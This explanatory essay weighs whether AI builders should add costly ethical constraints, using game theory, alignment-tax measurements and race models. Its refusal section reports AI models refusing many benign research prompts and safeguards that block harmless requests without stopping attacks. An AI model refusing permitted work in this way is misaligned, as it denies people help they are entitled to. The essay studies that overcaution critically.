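# Should AI builders be encouraged to build in ethical constraints? The arguments and the incentive problem

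## What does it mean to build ethical constraints into an AI, and what is the dispute?

An ethical constraint in an AI system is a feature that limits what the system will do, for moral or safety reasons, even when a user wants more. A chatbot that declines to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen has one, and so does a self-driving car with a speed cap. These features take builders time or money to add, or reduce performance, while much of the benefit goes to people who never buy the product. For more than twenty years, researchers have argued over whether it makes sense to urge builders to include constraints that their competitors may leave out.

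Suppose a company has just trained a language model that works well and has customers waiting for it. The model also answers dangerous requests, and gives a tester a synthesis route for a nerve agent when asked. The company can release the model now, or spend three months training it to refuse such requests and checking that it does so reliably. A rival will start selling a comparable model in six weeks, and no law requires the company to do this extra work.

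### Where the limits can sit

Refusal training builds the limit into the model. Developers reward some responses and penalise others until the model refuses certain requests or weighs potential harm to third parties. These trained values stay with the model wherever it is used.

Other limits are added around a deployed model without changing its dispositions. A separate program might check each request and block those about weapons, or a human might have to approve any large payment before an AI agent makes it. A company can add these safeguards quickly and, under pressure, switch them off as quickly.

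A company can also limit what it builds, and when. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) say that responsible development includes being willing to delay a release or abandon a project that fails to meet a high safety bar. One of their examples is a firm that refuses to build a certain kind of facial recognition system because it could undermine civil liberties. Such limits apply to the company rather than to an AI system, which may never be built.

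Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, divide the field in nearly the same way, into internal constraints, external constraints and proposals for societal action. The societal proposals go beyond a single company's choices to include government regulation and abandoning the research altogether.

### The two positions

The case against urging the team to wait is that a rival would benefit from the delay. Customers who cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one will buy whichever is earlier or better, and money, data and talented staff follow the customers. Anyone who wants the nerve-agent recipe can still get it from the rival's model, and the people who worried about it have less say over what comes next. The advice also affects only the builders who listen. Builders out for profit will add any constraint that customers will pay for, even if nobody urges them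 to. Moral appeals therefore matter only for constraints that customers won't pay for, and the extra cost of these (usually called the alignment tax) handicaps exactly the builders one would most like to see in front.

Someone on the other side can accept most of this argument about markets and still tell the team to wait. Many harms grow with the number of unconstrained systems and the number of people using them, so one careful company reduces the harm whatever its rivals do. Once one firm has shown that building reliable refusals takes three months rather than three years, competitors can copy the method and a legislature can require it. If a careful builder drops its constraints to stay ahead, it removes the reason for wanting it ahead. A bad enough accident would also hurt its own staff more than losing a quarter's business would.

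The case for one builder adding constraints depends largely on whether harm accumulates across many AI systems or a single system could cause all of it. Harm from helping with fraud or harassment seems to accumulate, so the argument for caution is strong there. If a single unconstrained system could cause a catastrophe on its own, a careless rival could cause one despite everyone else's precautions, and one builder's constraints would do much less to prevent it.

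The cautious side also gives two separate pieces of advice, which are easily confused because both involve restraint. One is to keep the constraints and go on competing against rivals who have none. The other is to slow down, or not to build the technology at all. In the three-month example they coincide, because the refusals take time. But the team could do one without the other. It could ship today with a crude filter that also blocks many harmless chemistry questions, or hold the model back for a year without changing it. A company that keeps its constraints while selling still earns money and sets an example. A company that stops gives up both, and the benefit to the world depends on whether others fill the gap. An argument against stopping is therefore not in itself an argument against building in constraints, or vice versa.

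### Friendly AI and the quarrel of 2003

Early writers worried about machines far more capable than any chatbot. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the goals and mental architecture that a benevolent AI would need. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "Friendly" was his technical term for a system that can make real-world plans and whose actions benefit people without harming them. He wanted friendliness to be the machine's own goal, so that nobody would have to restrain it from outside.

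In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison argued that the Singularity Institute (SIAI) was giving design advice to the wrong people. He expected the dangerous systems to run on five-billion-dollar computers, whose owners would choose the systems' values. Corporations would make profit the goal and governments would make it political and military power, even if their researchers preferred otherwise. He argued that only a strong public movement could force these owners to protect everyone's interests, through regulation and an agency to monitor AI development. The institute, by contrast, expected the most advanced projects to attract the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle the problem well.

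The next day Yudkowsky (2003) replied on the same mailing lists that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the danger was somebody doing it by accident, by building a mind without understanding how to give it any values reliably. He argued that anyone who understood enough to make a friendly AI would also understand the prisoner's dilemma, and could find a way to cooperate in nearly any real situation. He saw no chance of enforcing friendliness on a builder who opposed it. Later that month he challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would improve the odds. Hibbard answered on 29 May 2003 that his case rested on how probable unsafe AI was without regulation, and that he did not claim to know everything about how to regulate. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) still called for a broad political movement to regulate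 the motives of intelligent machines.

Hibbard was right about who would own the largest systems. Yudkowsky's confidence in cooperation looks weaker in hindsight, because two builders can both see that they would do better by holding back together and still have no way to check that the other is doing so. Yudkowsky's point about accidents still holds, because a regulator can't enforce a standard that nobody knows how to meet.

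### How many builders have to go along?

Yudkowsky returned to the problem in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), where he sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if one person or small group defects, and he thought such strategies unworkable. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group to act together, such as most members of a legislature or most countries in the United Nations, and building such a majority can take decades. A local strategy needs enough will, talent and money in one place to finish a specific task. He observed that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but vastly easier than achieving global political change.

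Which sort of strategy can work depends, on his account, on facts about AI that nobody gets to choose:

- If the first powerful AI cannot do catastrophic damage by itself, and a majority of friendly AIs can protect people from a few unfriendly ones, then it is enough for most builders to behave well. Researchers would copy one another's successes. A law that made them report their safety strategies, or penalised them for damage, would help even if it missed some cases.
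- If the first AI past some threshold could either wipe out humanity or stop any hostile successor from appearing, everything depends on whoever gets there first. One group's success would be sufficient, but that group must succeed at its first attempt, before anybody else builds to a lower standard.
- If a single AI could destroy humanity in spite of the friendly ones, and no AI could stop people from building more, only unanimity would help. He compared this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up.

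He thought sharp jumps in machine intelligence likely, so he planned for the case in which the first system decides everything.

The same chapter briefly discusses builders who deliberately cap what their AIs can do. Yudkowsky, who coined the term "friendly AI", wrote that if capped systems can neither defeat uncapped ones nor prevent people from making them, they "cancel out of the equation". This is a blunt early argument against one-sided limits on capability, but it doesn't count against giving AIs good values. In his view, good values become more urgent, because one system's values may settle the outcome for everybody.

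He also classified the two kinds of restraint differently. Speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy, slowing down a dangerous one is a difficult majoritarian strategy, and halting it tends to require unanimity, which he had already ruled out. A careful team can give its own model good values without anyone else's agreement, but it cannot slow the field by itself unless it is leading the field.

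Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed the proposals made by 2014 and argued that making only some AGIs safe is not enough, a point they thought people often forgot. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks.) A proposal also needs a mechanism to ensure that nearly all AGIs either start out safe or cannot do much harm. They also report a worry that, in a gradual transition where many AGIs compete with one another, those least constrained by goals such as respect for human values might prevail. They offer no model or data for this, and it assumes that such values are a competitive disadvantage, which need not be true of every constraint. For example, a trading system that will not defraud its customers may well keep more of them.

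### Keep or drop: the choice as a game

The most basic of economists' standard tools for analyzing when a builder will drop a costly constraint is the externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Failed brakes endanger the driver, who bought the car, but also pedestrians, who had no part in the sale. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm to people outside the sale because they don't bear the costs of that harm.

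In the three-month choice, suppose the constraint costs the builder 3 units. Leaving it out does expected harm of 2 units to the builder, through lawsuits and lost reputation, and 18 units to everyone else.

| | Effect on the builder | Effect on everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the constraint** | −3 | 0 |
| **Drop the constraint** | −2 | −18 |

The builder gains 1 by dropping the constraint, and the world as a whole loses 17.

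The example now adds the rival. Each builder earns 5 from its model before any of these losses, and each constraint dropped by either builder reduces both builders' payoffs by 2. The rest of the harm falls on the public, and a purely self-interested builder ignores it. In the first case, keeping the constraint reduces a builder's payoff by only 1. Builder A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Cheap constraint | B keeps the constraint | B drops the constraint |
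|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the constraint** | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **A drops the constraint** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Here the only equilibrium is for both A and B to keep the constraint. Each loses 1 by dropping it, whatever the other does, so neither needs moral persuasion to keep it.

Raise the cost of keeping the constraint back to 3, and leave everything else alone.

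| Prisoner's dilemma | B keeps the constraint | B drops the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the constraint** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A drops the constraint** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the constraint, A gets 3 by dropping it and 2 by keeping it. If B drops it, A gets 1 by dropping it and 0 by keeping it. A therefore does better by dropping it either way. The same is true for B, so both drop it and get 1, when they could have had 2 by keeping it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who would discourage one-sided constraints usually have something like it in mind. If an appeal to A's conscience works, A's payoff falls from 1 to 0 and B's rises from 1 to 3.

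How much a builder loses by keeping a constraint may depend on what its rival does, though. When a three-month delay hurts the team, much of the loss comes from customers going to a company that did not wait. If both companies wait, neither loses customers to the other. Suppose a builder that keeps the constraint loses 1 if its rival also keeps it, and 3 if its rival does not.

| Stag hunt | B keeps the constraint | B drops the constraint |
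|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the constraint** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A drops the constraint** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria: both keep the constraint, or both drop it. With these numbers, A does better by keeping the constraint if it thinks B is more likely than not to keep it too. A therefore needs assurance about B, which is much less to ask than self-sacrifice.

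Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make AI companies more likely to cooperate, and each has a place in this last table. Trust is the probability A assigns to B keeping the constraint. The other four are payoffs: a large shared gain when both keep it (the 4), a limited loss for a builder who keeps it alone (the 0), a limited gain for one who drops it alone (the 3), and a heavy shared loss when both drop it (the 1). Having few players may also help. Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, modelled cooperation problems ranging from group hunting to global warming and found that small groups facing a high risk of collective failure were significantly more likely to coordinate. This is encouraging because few companies can afford to build the largest AI systems, but only if those companies believe the risk is high and would fall on them too.

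Unlike formal models of AI races, the tables leave out timing and the chance of winning. They also rest on the assumption that builders care only about their own payoffs. Askell and colleagues, who wrote their paper at OpenAI, make the same assumption to model a worst case, but say it is implausible because companies are run by people, many of whom care about what their products do. They also warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. This could happen in the stag hunt, because a builder that has heard often enough that its rivals will drop the constraint expects a payoff of 0 from keeping its own and 1 from dropping it.

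## What do constraints cost the builder, and what do they earn?

Whether builders A and B faced a prisoner's dilemma depended on the example's assumed cost of the constraint. Both kept the constraint at a cost of 1 and dropped it at a cost of 3. Measured costs range from almost nothing to half of a model's score on reasoning tests, depending on the method and on what counts as a cost.

### The alignment tax and its parts

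The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the alignment tax as the additional cost of making an AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. "Aligned" means roughly that the system does what people intend and avoids harm. For a company, the tax includes computing time to check every request, refusals to some customers who meant no harm, release delays for testing, and staff time that could have gone into the next product. The constrained model may also do worse at mathematics or coding.

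LessWrong's *Alignment tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With a maximal tax, aligning the system destroys all its performance, so the choice is between unaligned AI and no AI. The actual tax is presumably somewhere in between, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with it. Companies and governments can become willing to pay the tax, either because they are persuaded to or because they coordinate so that they all pay. Researchers can also reduce it, by speeding up work on algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align.

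One approach is to urge builders to add constraints. Another is to make constraints less burdensome, so that builders need less urging. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to implement and does little damage to the model's general ability. The paper's own technique adds synthetic text to the ordinary training data, and it appears to have only a marginal effect on what the model can do.

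Researchers mostly measure lost capability, because standard tests make it easy to measure. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as

tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

on a general set of tests. If the model improves, the tax is negative. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use nearly the same formula but count only losses, so an improvement shows up as a tax of zero.

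The two papers also compare the safe model with different baselines. The first uses a model fresh from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, while Sun and colleagues use a finished reasoning model. A raw text predictor is a poor product, so almost any training that teaches it to answer questions will look good by comparison. Much of the apparent conflict between early and recent measurements comes from this difference in baselines.

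### Early results: a tax that shrank with size

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, which now sells the Claude models, tested a very light constraint in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They placed 14 invented conversations with a polite, accurate assistant before each task, then compared test scores with and without this prompt. Their models had from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On two Python coding tests, the prompt made the smaller models significantly worse but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, it lowered scores slightly at every model size, though formatting changes affected scores much more. The researchers warned that stronger interventions might still hurt performance, and none of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing to help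 with anything harmful.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the system's outputs, and OpenAI then trained it towards the answers they preferred. At first, the model got worse at reading comprehension and French–English translation. The team called this an alignment tax and worried that it gives people a reason to use more capable but unaligned models. Mixing ordinary pretraining text back into the training removed most of the loss, though the model still did worse than GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

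The reinforcement learning stage for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Contractors preferred that model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the comparison and included training against harmful answers. Their small models performed much worse after the training, a loss they called a severe "alignment tax". The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than the raw versions on tests without worked examples, and equally well on tests with them. They concluded there is little reason to deploy a model without this training.

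That was probably right for the raw models of 2022. But it doesn't show that refusals have no downside, because the same training also taught the models to be helpful, which is what most users notice. Bai and colleagues point out that InstructGPT had no specific training in harmlessness, and when asked for toxic text it produced much more than GPT-3 did. They also found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict directly. A model trained only to predict which answer people find more helpful did much worse than chance at picking the more harmless one, and the reverse was also true. Larger models trained on both kinds of data handled the conflict better, but it did not disappear.

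### Reasoning models: the tax returns

By 2025, reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, let a builder start from a useful product and measure what refusal training took away. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety Tax* with s1.1-32B, an openly available reasoning model. They trained it for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, which followed a short fixed thought in one dataset (DirectRefusal) and long reasoning in the other (SafeChain). They measured the model's average accuracy on two mathematics tests and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA), and counted how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new harmful questions.

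| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model almost completely safe by this measure, but left it worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by 7 points and removed only about half of the harmful answers. On another model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered the score on the science questions by 8 points and did not improve safety. The training took at most 15 minutes on eight high-end chips, so the builder's loss was nearly all in the model's ability.

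These figures come from crude safety training. Huang and colleagues used a small dataset with no reasoning problems mixed in, although mixing in other material had worked for InstructGPT. A company that wants to sell its model would train it more carefully. Even so, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that better methods reduced the loss but left a slight one.

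At each training step, a method by Sun and colleagues computes which change would make the model safer and which would make it reason better. Where the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the average score on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8, while the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8. On a model twice that size, the average for mathematics, coding and knowledge rose slightly.

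Safety training also made the model much more likely to refuse harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. It wrongly refused 4.67% of them before the training and 47.67% afterwards. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.33%, but worsened safety test results by about 3 points. Sun and colleagues say their method effectively eliminates the safety tax, which is roughly true of exam scores, but a customer with borderline questions would still be refused almost five times as often as before safety training.

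### Refusals, and what counting them misses

Test sets of borderline prompts exaggerate how often ordinary users get a refusal, since most people never ask harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. But some customers' work regularly involves borderline requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) put identical biological research prompts to many models. Refusal rates ranged from 0.6% for three models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these benign prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, which suggests that many of its refusals had little to do with risk. A biologist who gets such refusals can easily find another model.

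A safeguard may also make a model less useful without protecting anybody. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured several defences separately and in combination. One of them, a prompt that primes the model to refuse, stopped none of the attacks, but with it the model refused 39 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 8 without any defence. If a builder's seriousness were judged by how much its model refuses, this prompt would have received the highest mark.

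Counting refusals can also understate how much constraints reduce a model's helpfulness. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) removed the internal direction that produces refusals from four large open models. They gave the original and modified versions the same harmless but sensitive-looking prompts in six languages, and had another model, GPT-5-mini, judge which answer was more helpful. Their "safety cost" is the share of cases in which the unconstrained version's answer was judged more helpful. On two of the three prompt sets, the two versions refused at nearly the same rate in most settings, but the safety cost was still substantial. The constrained models gave answers with fewer usable details and narrower coverage.

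This cost was generally higher in languages other than English, and in many cases speakers of those languages also got less protection. The results depend on a machine judge and an imperfect way of removing safety training. If they hold up, a company that tests its safeguards only in English will underestimate their cost in products it sells abroad.

### Published costs of deployed safeguards

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on the drawbacks of one family of safeguards, called constitutional classifiers. These are separate programs that monitor a conversation and block content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first practical version increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. Anthropic's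 summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, adds that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the next version, reports that even these costs "limited the deployment viability" of the first. The replacement works in two stages. A probe that needs very little computing screens all traffic by reading the internal signals the model already produces while writing its answer. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a classifier that needs more computing and reads the question and answer together. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing but does not annoy a customer.

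According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the new system adds about 1% to the computing needed and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, or one in 2,000. In about a year, the added computing fell by roughly 96% and the refusals of harmless requests by 87%, so Christiano's second approach can work. But twenty-nine Anthropic employees signed the paper, and testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system. A small company could not easily do that much work, though it could copy the published design.

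A builder can still choose constraints with much larger drawbacks. Anthropic set the classifiers for Fable 5, a model released in 2026, to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* calls this a safety margin, and says that the company made it much larger than in any earlier launch and expected it to frustrate users. A larger margin blocks more dangerous requests, but also more harmless ones. Blocked requests usually go to a weaker model, so customers get a worse answer instead of none.

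Logan Kelly, on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, relays Anthropic's scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The model scores 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks, with the safeguards that ordinary customers get, and 60.9% with the lighter set for trusted users. Because both versions have safeguards, the 5-point difference shows only the effect of moving from the lighter set to the heavier one, and the drop from a model with no safeguards may be larger.

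Delay is harder to quantify. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that tuning a classifier takes time and iteration because developers must reduce false alarms and missed dangers together. The company once tried to avoid a delay by launching Fable 5 with hidden safeguards for requests about developing advanced language models. Its explanation, reproduced by Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, was that users can search visible safeguards for weak points, so making them strong enough takes longer. Anthropic later called the decision the wrong trade-off and promised to make the safeguards visible.

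### Do customers pay for constraints?

Some safety work raises the builder's profit within a year or so, which people in the field call an alignment windfall. Volvo built its reputation on safe cars, and an AI company might build its own on safe models. Businesses also have reason to want a model that doesn't invent facts, insult their customers or delete their files. If these incentives are strong enough, constraints earn the builder more than they cost, and competition pushes builders towards them.

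InstructGPT is the best evidence for this. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on prompts that OpenAI's customers had submitted. On tasks where the answer should use only information from a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A firm that uses a model to summarise contracts would surely pay for that improvement. But contractors rated the outputs, so the study shows what such customers probably want and didn't measure what they spent.

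The evidence looks different for limits that protect outsiders. Anthropic has kept trying to reduce false alarms since launching Fable 5, and Kelly tells businesses that interruptions they had adjusted their workflows around now happen less often. The company also offers vetted customers the version with lighter safeguards. If businesses valued the heavier safeguards for their own sake, it would be odd to reserve lighter ones for the most trusted customers. Businesses probably tolerate the limits because they want a model that does the job. And although the average refusal rate is one in 2,000, the rate may be much higher for a vaccine laboratory or a security firm, whose work resembles what the classifiers are built to detect.

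A safeguard can also earn money by making a release possible. Anthropic says on its help pages that it launched the Fable models with safeguards so that general users could have the vast majority of the models' capabilities. If the company would otherwise have kept the models to itself, all the revenue from the release is due to the safeguards. Only a builder that was already cautious gains in this way. A careless rival would have released the models anyway, so the same safeguards would only add to its costs.

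A careful company's high revenue doesn't prove that safety attracts customers, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The company may sell well because its models write good code or because it reached business customers early. Its revenue may also explain its caution, since a rich company can afford a large safety team. And it might have earned more without the constraints. Measuring the effect of safeguards on sales would require selling the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, ideally with customers randomly assigned to each. The Fable and Mythos scores come close to the required comparison of models, but they measure performance rather than purchases.

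### Why a worthwhile safeguard gets left out

A safeguard can increase sales. It also prevents accidents, but the builder may get only a small share of that benefit. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose a safeguard costs 20 million dollars and lowers the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost the builder 1 billion dollars in damages and lost business, and everyone else 10 billion. The table shows each loss multiplied by 0.01, the reduction in risk.

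| Millions of dollars (invented) | Builder | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost of the safeguard** | −20 | 0 |
| **Expected accident losses avoided** | +10 | +100 |
| **Net effect** | −10 | +100 |

The safeguard would cost the builder 20 million and save it an expected 10 million in accident losses, so the builder leaves it out. The safeguard would also have saved everyone else 100 million. Society therefore misses out on a net gain of 90 million because the builder, who makes the decision, would have lost 10 million.

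Nobody in this example is reckless or misinformed, and the builder may regret the result. Self-interest would be enough to reverse the decision if better engineering, a subsidy or cheaper computing brought the cost below 10 million. The savings engineers made on constitutional classifiers were proportionally much larger than that. Extra sales worth more than 10 million in profit would also reverse the decision. But refusals can just as easily reduce sales, and if they drove away 15 million in profit, the builder's net loss would grow from 10 to 25 million.

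The example also makes the builder's incentives look stronger than they are. The 20 million is a budgeted cost, while the percentage point is a guess about an accident that has not happened. A company also cannot lose more than it has, so for a start-up worth 300 million dollars, the expected saving is at most 3 million, however much damage its model could do.

### Which constraints pay for themselves

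Constraints tend to be profitable for the builder when they protect the buyer. Examples include following instructions, sticking to the supplied documents and leaving a customer's files alone.

Builders earn little from narrow limits on requests that few customers make, but these limits have become cheap enough that a builder only slightly concerned about ethics or lawsuits can afford them. They stay cheap only if they stay narrow. In biology and computer security, legitimate work looks like dangerous work, so broader limits turn away paying experts who can go elsewhere.

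Protection against a rare disaster that would mostly hurt outsiders is the constraint least likely to earn back its cost. Customers hardly notice it, and most of the benefit goes to people who will never pay the builder. A builder who adds it must either be willing to lose money or expect others to make leaving it out more expensive.

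## Why would a builder who wants a safe outcome still leave safeguards out?

The builder in the last example left out a 20-million-dollar safeguard because most of the accident's cost would have fallen on other people. That doesn't explain why a builder would risk an accident that would destroy it too. Economists and philosophers have built models in which a company cuts its precautions even though its leaders believe that an unsafe AI could kill everyone, themselves included. The company does this because it cares about who wins as well as about safety.

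The best-known of these models is in *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Capabilities are random, and every value between 0 and a maximum μ is equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is

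c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and each unit of safety costs it one unit of score.

The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose s = 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster, and a disaster is equally bad for every team.

| Outcome | A team's payoff |
|---|---|
| It wins, and its AI is safe | 1 |
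| Another team wins, and that team's AI is safe | 1 − e |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it is safe. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. This enmity can be purely commercial. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to companies and suggests that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster if being first brings little advantage, or if a disaster would damage an economy the firm depends on.

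The maximum capability μ determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team can gain at most 1 point by dropping all its precautions. That point rarely changes who wins if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it nearly always does if they range from 0 to 0.1.

### Balancing the chance of winning against the risk

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position in 2013, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All teams then face the same decision, so they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

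Now let one team lower its safety by a small amount ε. This has two effects on its expected payoff:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival raises its expected payoff from s(1 − e) to s, a difference of se. The benefit is therefore ε × se/μ.
- If it was going to win anyway, the chance of a disaster is now higher by ε. It wins 1/n of the time, so the cost is ε/n.

Cutting safety pays as long as the benefit exceeds the cost. The two are equal when se/μ = 1/n, which gives the equilibrium:

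s = μ/(en)

If μ/(en) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). Some values for μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

The two teams in the first row would both be better off with complete safety. Each would win half the time and nobody would suffer a disaster, so each would expect a payoff of 0.5. But if one team cuts its safety to 0.9 while the other stays at 1, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its payoff to about 0.54, while the careful team's payoff falls to about 0.41. The careful team then has a reason to cut too, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where each expects a payoff of 0.25. This is much like the prisoner's dilemma between builders A and B, except that these teams take the risk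 even though they, and not the public, suffer all the harm.

Each team has more reason to cut safeguards when more teams are competing. In a field of five, a team's own carelessness has consequences only one time in five, because the rest of the time another team's AI determines the outcome. But a small cut in safeguards still improves its chance of winning as much as it would in a field of two.

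In equilibrium, every team takes full precautions, however keen it is to win, if capability counts for enough or enmity is low enough. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested steering research towards approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage, encouraging teams to merge, and lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims.

### Why more information can raise the danger

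Surprisingly, the risk of disaster in the model depends on what the teams know about capability. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, if neither knows its own capability or the other's, the formula gives s = 2/2 = 1, and there is no risk of disaster.

If each team knows its own capability x but not its rival's, each sets its safety at x/2 in equilibrium. A team's score is then also x/2, and scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so cutting safety by a small amount ε raises the chance of winning by ε. Winning is worth x/2 to the team and losing is worth nothing, so the team gains ε × x/2. But the cut also makes winning worth ε less, and the team's existing chance of winning is x/2, so at every x it loses as much as it gains.

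A weak team takes few precautions because it seldom wins, and its carelessness does no harm when it loses. Sometimes, though, both teams are weak, and then one of them wins with poor precautions. The higher of two capabilities has probability density x/2 on the range from 0 to 2, so the overall risk is

∫₀² (1 − x/2)(x/2) dx = 1/3

For any number of teams, safety is x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. As long as μ is no greater than en − e + 1, the risk is

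1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

which also gives 1/3 here.

Finally, let both teams know both capabilities. The stronger team has a lead, Δ. The weaker one can overtake it only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If it does, its payoff is about s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. If it concedes, it gets s(1 − e). Conceding is at least as good when s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader lowers its safety to that level and stays ahead. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader takes precautions of only 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. It can afford complete safety only with a lead of 1 or more, which happens in a quarter of races. The average over all possible leads is

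∫₀¹ (1 − Δ)(2 − Δ)/2 dΔ = 5/12

| What the two teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

The teams here are safer when they don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because each has to decide as if it were average. A team that knows it is behind leaves out safeguards to improve its chances, and two teams that know they are close push each other to leave out more.

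In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, but either of the other two cases can be the riskier one. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when everything is public. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five, because the most capable of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

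The model is not a good reason for AI companies to hide their progress from one another, because it assumes that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, changed this rule so that a small lead improves the odds of winning without guaranteeing it. They found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are highly decisive. When luck matters more, teams gain less by cutting corners, and those that learn they are far apart compete less hard. The danger remains only when teams learn that they are nearly level. Luck plays a large part in research, so this version seems closer to real AI development. Secrecy also makes trust and agreements harder to establish, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged.

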